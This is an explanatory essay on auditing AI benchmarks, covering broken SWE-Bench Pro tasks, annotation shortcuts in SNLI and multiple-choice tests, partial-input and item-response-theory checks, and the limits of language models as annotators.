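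According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software first screened every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 tasks judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five trained engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two results as about 30%.

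The engineers had to form their own opinion before they could see the software's analysis, which made them less likely to follow it. They escalated disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined five labels into one verdict, although a figure like 34.1% could change substantially depending on whether one flag was enough to call a task broken or a majority was needed. It also doesn't mention including tasks that the software had passed. Without such tasks, we can't tell how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken, or how many of the 445 tasks that neither review covered are broken.

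The two reviews overlapped in 74% of cases on what was wrong with a task. They differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. The 2024 rubric had left this type of defect to the "other major issues" question.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 249 of the 731 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, but a model that scores 80.3% has passed 587. It must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, either because the tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered what they required. Defects in this benchmark could therefore raise scores as well as lower them.

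OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it. Scale AI kept the benchmark and repaired it. By October 2026, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. About half of these tasks had problems only with the grading software or its setup. Excluding those tasks and some miscellaneous edits leaves 212 (29%) with unstated requirements, contradictions, weak tests or instructions that gave away the solution. This is close to OpenAI's 30%, though the two sets of tasks may differ.

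Their procedure gave the final decision to 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours adjudicating the 200 tasks that the two reviews had flagged and had to cite the relevant line of the task for every verdict. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, which a rule of discarding every flagged task would have removed. When they rewrote an instruction, the change went ahead only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote code for the new version that passed the hidden tests.

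## Agreement cannot detect shortcuts

The SWE-bench audits found defects that the original annotators had missed or tolerated. More annotators or more time would have caught some of these defects earlier, but would not help detect shortcuts, because a shortcut is not a fault in any single item.

The formula for kappa uses only the annotators' labels, not the wording of the items. A shortcut is a relation between that wording and the labels across the dataset, so kappa can equal 1 no matter how strong the shortcut is.

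Suppose annotators label 100 natural language inference items and agree on every one, calling 50 of them contradictions and 50 entailments. Observed agreement is 1 and chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The word "not" appears in the second sentence of 45 items:

| | Contains "not" | No "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Entailment | 5 | 45 | 50 |

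A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not", and "entailment" otherwise, gets 40 + 45 = 85 items right without using the first sentence of any item.

Suppose the writers had phrased the items so that "not" appeared in 20 contradictions and 20 entailments. The program would get 20 + 30 = 50 right, no better than chance. The annotators' labels would be the same, so kappa would still be 1.

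Annotators can even agree because they use the same shortcut. If two tired annotators both label the original items by looking for "not", they will agree on all 100, for a kappa of 1, but each will mislabel 15.

Applying a rubric to one item at a time doesn't help either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) that people can't catch such patterns by inspecting individual examples.

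### How SNLI passed its agreement check

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how about 2,500 crowd workers wrote it. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote three new captions to pair with it: one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

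The researchers then checked about 57,000 of the pairs. Four more workers labeled each one, which made five labels with the writer's own. After finding some random guessing in an early batch, the researchers restricted this work to about 30 trusted people. The results were good:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| At least three of the five labels matched | 98% |
| All five labels matched | 58.3% |
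| The majority label was the one the writer intended | 91.2% |
| Fleiss' kappa, all labels | 0.70 |
| Fleiss' kappa for contradiction, entailment and neutral | 0.77, 0.72 and 0.60 |

The three labels were about equally common, so two workers would agree by chance about a third of the time. A kappa of 0.70 therefore means that they chose the same label about 80% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the corpus was good enough "to pose a challenging but realistic machine learning task".

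Three years later, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences without the original captions. It used only counts of words and pairs of neighboring words, but it correctly predicted 67.0% of the labels in the test set, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset that workers wrote in a similar way about more varied texts, it reached about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

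Many of the cues are easy to understand. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping" (a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes). "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Entailments used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral sentences tended to add a reason or purpose. Length was also a cue, as half of all sentences with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

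The classifier reached 67% by adding up many weak cues. "Sleeping" was one of the strongest signs of contradiction but appeared in only about 3% of contradictions, so a reviewer searching for one suspicious word would have found little.

### How the instructions primed the writers

Workers wanted to write sentences quickly and settled on a few reliable methods. The instructions probably suggested some of them. They used a single caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", with one example for each label:

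| Label | Example in the instructions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Replace specific words with general ones and drop the number |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Describe an incompatible activity |

The workers' sentences followed the same methods and even reused the words "animals" and "outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers, although the study had no comparison group that wrote without it.

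A dataset can contain a shortcut even when every label is correct, because the shortcut comes from the distribution of the examples. In one SNLI pair, a man inspects a uniform in the first sentence, and the second is "The man is sleeping." All five labels were "contradiction", which is correct. The pair contributes to the high kappa, but it also adds one more case in which "sleeping" signals a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues made this point when they wrote that artifacts make no single example incorrect.

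### Partial-input tests

The 2018 experiment is a partial-input test. The researcher keeps one part of each item, deletes the rest from the training and test sets, and trains a new model on what remains. If the model clearly beats a baseline, such as always giving the most common label, that part contains cues to the answer.

A model that fails the test doesn't prove that the dataset is clean. To show this, Feng and colleagues put code words into SNLI pairs. The first sentence received A, C or E, and the second received B, D or F, in combinations that gave away the label:

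| Label | Code words in the first and second sentences |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A and B, C and D, or E and F |
| Contradiction | A and F, C and B, or E and D |
| Neutral | A and D, C and F, or E and B |

Each of the six code words appears once with each label, so no code word predicts the label on its own. A partial-input test on either sentence would not detect the code. But a model that received both sentences could get every label right by memorizing nine combinations.

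The real SNLI also has cues that depend on both sentences. Feng and colleagues took a model that saw only the second sentence and added the last noun of the first to its input, which raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. With the extra noun, the model solved 15% of the pairs it had previously missed. For example, it learned that "camera" followed by a sentence about a crying boy meant contradiction, apparently because children in these captions smile at cameras.

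### Whether models use the cues

A successful partial-input test shows that a model could use a cue, but not that it does. Gururangan and colleagues thought that models did use such cues. They split SNLI's test set into pairs their partial-input classifier labeled correctly and pairs it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, but the second group may also have been harder for other reasons.

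Editing the items is a more direct test. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained one model on full SNLI pairs and another on the second sentences alone. They took pairs whose second sentence probably contained cues and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the first sentence describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, and the second contradicts it by describing a girl riding her ox in a desert. In the edited version, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the second sentence is true.

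A model that ignored the first sentence would have repeated its old answer. The full model was right on 76% to 90% of the edited pairs for five of the six kinds of label change, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It therefore usually used the first sentence, but not reliably. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such cues depends on the task and the data.

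In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) paired multiple-choice questions that had the same two options but different correct answers, such as "the sun" for one and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options can't beat chance on such pairs. Twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order on 820 of these questions as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. So no model ranked where it did mainly because of the options, but the order would also hold if all twelve relied on the options to a similar degree.

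*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines a benchmark for identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail, given a log of the run. The benchmark's designers inserted the errors on purpose, and in 311 runs of one agent, ALFAgent, their method accidentally made the agent's written reasoning almost always stop after the faulty step. Choosing the last step with any written reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark, scored 58.8%.

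Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. Models not trained on the benchmark lost at most 9 points. Models fine-tuned on its labels, which had scored between 99.7% and 100%, lost 31 to 99 points.

These models may differ from the SNLI model because their cue was stronger. A model trained on ALFAgent's labels could get almost everything right from the cue alone, so nothing in its training pushed it to look for the error. In SNLI, the second sentence alone was enough to predict only about 70% of the labels, so a model had to use the first sentence as well to do better.

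### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests have their own partial-input test, in which a model receives the options but not the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone and tested it on items held back from training:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Random guessing |
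|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

These figures are minimums, since a better classifier might find more. Without the training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a designer who had just prompted it would have underestimated the problem.

Shortcuts seem to work better when language models write the options. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. When Chandak and colleagues tested a version of MMLU generated by the YourBench software, accuracy from the options alone was 61%, compared with 39% for the original. YourBench's annotation criteria covered the question and its source text, so they would not have revealed a difference between right and wrong options.

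The extra options can also make questions flawed. In their *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues estimated that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the options added as a wrong answer is "does not change", which means the same thing.

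A model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone without cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 of the models' explanations. Sometimes the models relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models tried to guess the missing ARC question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one.

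To count shortcuts, the *BenchMarker* audit flags an item only if models choose the right option without the question and also fail to reconstruct the question. Requiring both conditions reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

That reduction is probably too generous. A model may "reconstruct" a question because it memorized the item, and the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. A model's written explanation also may not show how it reached its answer. Even genuine inference from the options can be a problem if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can produce an answer unaided. Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend removing the options and having a language model compare the free response with the reference answer. This rules out shortcuts in the options but not in the question, and it works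 only for questions specific enough to have one answer without the options.

### Filtering out the cues

Adversarial filtering uses the partial-input test to repair a benchmark. The designer runs a model on part of each item and deletes or replaces the items the model gets right. With the "not" program as the filter, this would delete 85 of the 100 items at the start of this section. The remaining 15 would be 10 contradictions without "not" and 5 entailments with it, so a program that reversed the rule would get all of them right.

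Gururangan and colleagues warned that if a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Filtering also removes useful items, such as those that test whether a model knows that a dog is an animal.

A stronger model may find cues that a filter missed. HellaSwag is a test of choosing the best ending for a short text, and GoldenSwag is a subset of it selected to reduce several known faults. Models merely prompted with the endings did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the endings, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

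Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether models could answer 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges by seeing only the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options in eight shuffled orders, and Ovcharov dropped every item Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Given only the options for the remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

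Scores like these need a correction, because a model that favors one position will beat 25% if the right answer is often there. The score expected from habit alone is

habit score = Σ (share of the model's answers at a position) × (share of correct answers at that position)

Llama 3.1 8B's score of 29.2% is weak evidence that it used cues. It chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the items, so that habit alone would have earned it about 28.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no such habit, and it scored 26.5 points more than letter preference would explain. Of the 18 models not used for filtering, four had an excess of 8 points or more, and the others had about 3 points at most.

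GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on the rejected items when it saw only the options, so the filter did find items that can often be answered without the question. The options-only score on the items it kept may come mostly from legal knowledge. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that knows the code can recognize it without the question. Ovcharov found no evidence that the models had memorized the exam itself. The options-only score therefore still reflects knowledge of the law, but not the ability to apply it to the question.

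Ovcharov suggests filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller benchmark. That should remove more cues, but a later model could still find others.

### Balancing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across labels instead of deleting the items that contain them. In the "not" example, a designer could add 35 entailments that contain the word and 35 contradictions that don't. Each label would then have 40 items with "not" and 45 without, and the program would get exactly half of all the items right.

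However, designers can balance only the cues they know about, and SNLI had many weak ones. Balepur and Rudinger paired questions that share the same options, which balances every cue in the options at once. The resulting set is small, because they could form only 820 such questions from 7,611.

Rewriting the wrong options can overcorrect. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 exam questions with correct answers to other questions, so that every option was real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score when shown only the options fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. The options therefore still differ in a way that has nothing to do with the question. Someone could exploit this by rejecting the model's choice and guessing among the other three options, but would score only about 28%, so Ovcharov overstates the problem in calling the new set just as exploitable.

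Some question formats prevent models from answering correctly from the options alone. In the four-option questions of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options are labels such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when given only the options, close to the 25% expected from guessing, because the options have no legal content to recognize.

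### What instructions and rubrics can do

Avoiding a pattern while people write items is easier than removing it later. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied the instructions for 14 language benchmarks. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared a word pattern, which also appeared in about 60% of the items workers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, phrases such as "What is the name" appeared in about 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the collected questions.

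Some of this repetition could come from the task itself, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions of two benchmarks, with and without the examples:

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long", for questions about duration | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name", for Quoref | 32% | 8% |

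The experiment was small, but it provides the comparison that was missing for SNLI. The examples made both patterns more common, although "how long" was already frequent without them.

A repeated pattern becomes a shortcut when it goes with a particular answer, as in SNLI, where the examples showed a different method for each label. "How long" doesn't reveal the answer, so a test full of "How long" questions mainly has a problem of construct validity, meaning that it covers too little of the ability it is supposed to measure.

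Better instructions would show the same method under every label. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, they could offer these invented examples:

- Definitely true: "The dogs are not asleep."
- Possibly true: "The dogs are not on leashes."
- Definitely false: "The dogs are not moving."

Workers who copied these examples would use "not" equally often for all three labels. They might still overuse it, so Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing and varied pool of examples. They also advise designers to check for repeated word patterns during collection. Counting common words by label would show that "sleeping" was becoming common in contradictions early enough to ask workers for other kinds of sentence. A general warning may not be enough, since SNLI's guidance already told workers not to reuse the same sentence for many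 captions.

A rubric for reviewers can catch cues that are visible within one item. In the 2025 study of models' explanations, one ARC question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When "car engine" was replaced with "gas stove", which removed the cue, the model chose the glass bottle. A rule that options should be similar in content, length and grammar would have led a reviewer to make the same change. Finding a pattern across items, such as the right option being the longest in 150 of 200 questions, requires counting across the whole set.

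## Language models and response statistics as further checks

Reviewing a benchmark by hand takes a lot of expert time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so three annotators who each spent five minutes on every question would need 3,500 hours in total. Some defects, such as a grader that rejects a common way of writing the answer, tend to go unnoticed until many systems have attempted an item. Designers therefore supplement human labels with language models' judgments and with statistics on which models got which items right.

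### Items that strong models get wrong

Suppose ten models take a benchmark, and we divide them by total score into five strong and five weak ones. Three of the items might produce these results:

| Item | Strong models right | Weak models right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Wrong answer key | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −0.41 |
| Grader rejects every response | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Undefined |

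The last column is the correlation between being a strong model and being marked correct on the item. It is positive for the sound item because strong models answer it correctly more often. It is negative for the item with the wrong key because strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong, while weak ones sometimes match the key by mistake. A reviewer who started with the lowest correlations would soon reach that item.

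Truong and colleagues worked out when such a warning is justified. They assume that a model's average score captures everything the benchmark reveals about its ability, and that only ability links its responses to different items. It follows that responses obey the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct response = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. Greater ability raises the chance of a correct answer on every item, so success on any item should correlate positively with success on the others and with the total score.

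They tested three statistics: an item's correlation with the total score, its average correlation with the other items, and a coefficient that compares those links with what chance would produce. On GSM8K, each flagged invalid questions that the others missed, and all three did better than ranking the questions by Fleiss' kappa. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty.

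That percentage needs a baseline. With about 30 invalid questions among GSM8K's first 100, even a random selection would have looked bad there.

Some of the faults would have been hard to notice any other way. One safety question, written in heavy slang, asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better, presumably because their stories contained no ethnic stereotype. In a Thai exam question, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

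The assumptions can fail. If a benchmark combines skills that models don't tend to have together, a sound item may correlate negatively with the rest. A benchmark may also have fewer than 100 models, many of them similar, while human exams have thousands of varied test-takers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

### Testing whether an item has a ceiling

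Item response theory, the field that the Rasch model comes from, also has more flexible formulas. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies one of them to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and others ask which of several responses is better. The formula is

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(ability − b))

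Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong one does. A hard item with a correct key has a ceiling near 1 because a strong enough model will get it right, whereas an item with a wrong key should have a low ceiling.

The audit first estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items that were consistent with the overall ranking, so that wrong answer keys would not distort the scale. It then fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. When d is 0, the chance of matching the key falls from c toward zero as ability rises. The audit put an item on the review list if the fit with d at 0 was better.

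One item on the list is about two basketball players. Sasha scores 14 points in the first game, and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the second game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. Sasha's total is 14 + 4 = 18, but the answer key lists 14, an error copied from GSM8K.

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could fit. About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. But 3% of the unflagged items is about 550, so the method found only a little over half of the faulty items. A simpler rule, counting how many of the ten best models missed an item, reached 91.5% on the same top-200 test.

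These percentages come mostly from GPT-5.4, which judged whether each key was right after reading arguments from models on both sides. Removing GPT-5.4's own responses from the statistics barely changed the ranking, but GPT-5.4 could still make the same mistakes as the other models. The researchers reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when both answers were acceptable.

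The number of models matters here too. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

### Defects that affect all models alike

Response statistics depend on differences between models, so the correlation is undefined when a grader rejects every response to an item. The item response audit had to drop 1,685 items on which the models all gave the same answer. On 27 of them, every model had contradicted the key. The researchers checked these by hand and judged that the key was wrong on 22 and that both answers were acceptable on the other five. Items that every model fails therefore need a separate review list.

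An error that the models share with the answer key is worse, because the item looks easy and sound and nothing in the responses would reveal the error.

Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer when the key is right. On six of 165 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, weak models guessed almost at random while strong ones converged on an answer that differed from the key. The audit treats GPQA's keys as correct, so it counts these six as false alarms. Responses alone can't show whether the models or the key is wrong.

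Response statistics usually fail to detect shortcuts too. If stronger models are better at exploiting a cue, an item that contains it will correlate well with the total score.

### Models as annotators

A language model can also apply a rubric directly. Benchmarks for hallucination detectors, which try to recognize when a model has made something up, often depend on labels produced this way. Designers have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, then use software to label each answer as a hallucination or not.

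In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared these automated labels with human ones. Three small models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers, and a second independently labeled 300 of them. They agreed on 90.3% of those 300, with a kappa of 0.81.

Seven models then labeled the same answers under different instructions. One instruction counted anything the reference answer didn't support as a hallucination. Another counted only contradictions and false details, which was the rule the people had followed. If the question is what color the sky is and the reference is "blue", the answer "blue, specifically cerulean" fails the first rule and passes the second. Three of the models show how much the rule mattered:

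| Model | Rule | Kappa with the human labels | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Supported by the reference | 0.02 to 0.31 | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factually correct | 0.62 to 0.78 | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Supported by the reference | 0.69 to 0.74 | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factually correct | 0.71 to 0.76 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supported by the reference | 0.23 to 0.37 | 216 | 108 |
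| Llama-3-8B | Factually correct | 0.22 to 0.47 | 26 | 260 |

The kappas vary with which model wrote the answers, and the error counts are totals for all 900 answers. Under the first rule, GPT-5.4 labeled 778 answers as hallucinations, while the human annotator labeled 401. The rule caused most of that disagreement. GPT-5.4 applied it literally, and Claude Opus 4.7 may have scored better because it applied it more loosely. A control experiment with GPT-5-mini confirmed that the change of criterion mattered, not the length of the instructions.

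Older automated methods also erred mostly in one direction. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the person had accepted. ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, missed about three hallucinations for every answer it wrongly flagged.

With the right rule, GPT-5.4 disagreed with the human labels on 13.7% of the answers, not far above the 9.7% on which the two people disagreed with each other. But every comparison depends on one person's labels, which Valjakka and colleagues did not correct after finding disagreements.

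Models given the same instructions can still produce different labels. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models judge whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended care at home, a visit to a doctor, or tests and specialists. The models' average kappa was 0.118. On tests and specialists, two of them agreed on 97.58% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.000, because nearly all their labels were "no".

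The choice of model could reverse a result. According to OLMo's labels, the chatbot recommended a visit more often when patients gave few details. Qwen's labels for the same answers showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. There were no human labels to show which model was right. These models are much weaker than current ones, so 0.118 is a poor guide to how well the best models agree, but Liu and colleagues' advice to publish agreement between models applies to any model.

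### Agreement when errors are shared

High agreement between models can also mislead. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of the items, and the two possible labels are equally common. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6%:

| Correlation of errors | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong labels among those they agree on |
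|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.64 | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.78 | 5.2% |

Sharing errors makes the models agree more, while each label they agree on becomes less trustworthy.

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average of 0.39 between nine models from seven companies on natural language inference. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

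effective votes = number of models / [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation]

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. No matter how many similar models were added, the total would stay below 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels (9%) were counted as wrong because they differed from the majority label of 100 people. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people disagree on many of the items.

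A similar doubt applies to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Across 71 models on MMLU, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. But about 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, and when two strong models are both marked wrong on a question with an incorrect key, both may be right. For a model that scores 90%, faulty questions could account for much of the remaining 10%.

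Shared errors also limit majority votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts outperformed each of its members, even though the 21 votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors were more similar within a family of models than between families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt.

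A person who has seen a model's output is no longer an independent check on it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label conversation excerpts by theme, and showed some of them a model's suggestions. Those workers often adopted the suggestions and generally felt more confident, but they worked no faster. When their labels were used as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose significantly. HLE-Verified used model drafts to repair answer keys, which carries the same risk.

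The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoided this by making their own labels before seeing the model's. The model still caught some examples that people had overlooked.

### Ranking items for human review

Reviewers can also use a model to help choose which items to check first. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) tried this on two benchmarks for translating English into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every x, if x is a dog, then x is an animal".

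They began with a full human review, without looking at the outputs of the models they would later test. Two reviewers with training in logic each checked half of the items, then cross-checked the other half:

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| Ambiguous sentences | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| Reviewers disagreed on whether the formula was correct | 9.1% | 7% |
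| Reviewers disagreed on whether the sentence was ambiguous | 10.2% | 13% |

FOLIO's error rate is high partly because 73 of the 275 items are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole item count as wrong. The disagreement rates may be too low if the second reviewer could see the first one's verdict. With the corrections, Gemma 4's accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, and two other models gained 11 and 13 points.

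Brunello and colleagues then tested how much of this work a model could have saved. The model received each sentence with its original formula and the meaning of the symbols, and answered "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain). Unless the answer was "yes", it also proposed a new formula. People would review malformed outputs first, then those marked "?", then "no" and finally "yes".

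In a simulation with Gemma 4, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after a person had reviewed about 20% of the items, and MALLS after 5%. If the person had reviewed the original items in random order, reaching the same accuracy would have required reviewing 76% of the items on either benchmark. About half the items received a "yes", and over 97% of those were correct.

The ranking alone can't explain the reduction in human review, because the model also did much of the relabeling. Correcting 20% of FOLIO's items could raise its accuracy by at most 20 points, from 57.5% to 77.5%. The other 12.5 points or more must come from the model's new formulas, which the method keeps even if nobody reviews them. On MALLS, those formulas supply at least 27 of the 32 points gained.

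The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake, while a real one might follow the model's verdict. The method needs a model that rarely rejects correct formulas. Gemma 4 rejected about 3% of the correct formulas in FOLIO. The method introduced errors in at most 5% of 213 formulas already known to be correct. Brunello and colleagues advise checking a small sample before using the method on a new dataset or with a new model.

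Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 do a similar first pass on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, giving it each question, its key and several model responses. They report 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the questions o1 flagged were invalid. But only about 30 questions were invalid, so a single false alarm would have lowered precision to 97% at best. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly.

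### Replacing a human annotator

There is a good case for replacing some human annotators with models, which are cheaper, can read thousands of responses to find grader faults, and know more about many subjects than crowd workers do. Human annotators also make mistakes, so it is unreasonable to require a model to be perfect. In SWE-Bench Pro, a review led by AI agents found almost as many broken tasks as a review by engineers.

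The main objection to using language models as a check is that they tend to share errors. Three people who misread a question may do so in different ways, but three models are more likely to make the same mistake, and the models that the benchmark will rank may make it too. By Kohli's measure, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes on items where human annotators were worth 5.8.

A fair comparison should hold the model to the standard that human annotators meet. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn, and the model passes if it does well enough against at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label every item.

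*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The model passes if the fall stays within that margin in at least about 95% of the samples.

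Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. The outcome depended heavily on the dataset, and about 100 items were often enough for a decision. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that annotators share little judgment for the model to preserve.

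A test based on agreement can still penalize a model for being right. If most annotators get the Monty Hall puzzle wrong, a model that solves it will lower alpha and one that repeats their mistake will raise it. The test also replaces only one label at a time, so passing it doesn't justify replacing a whole panel with models that share errors.

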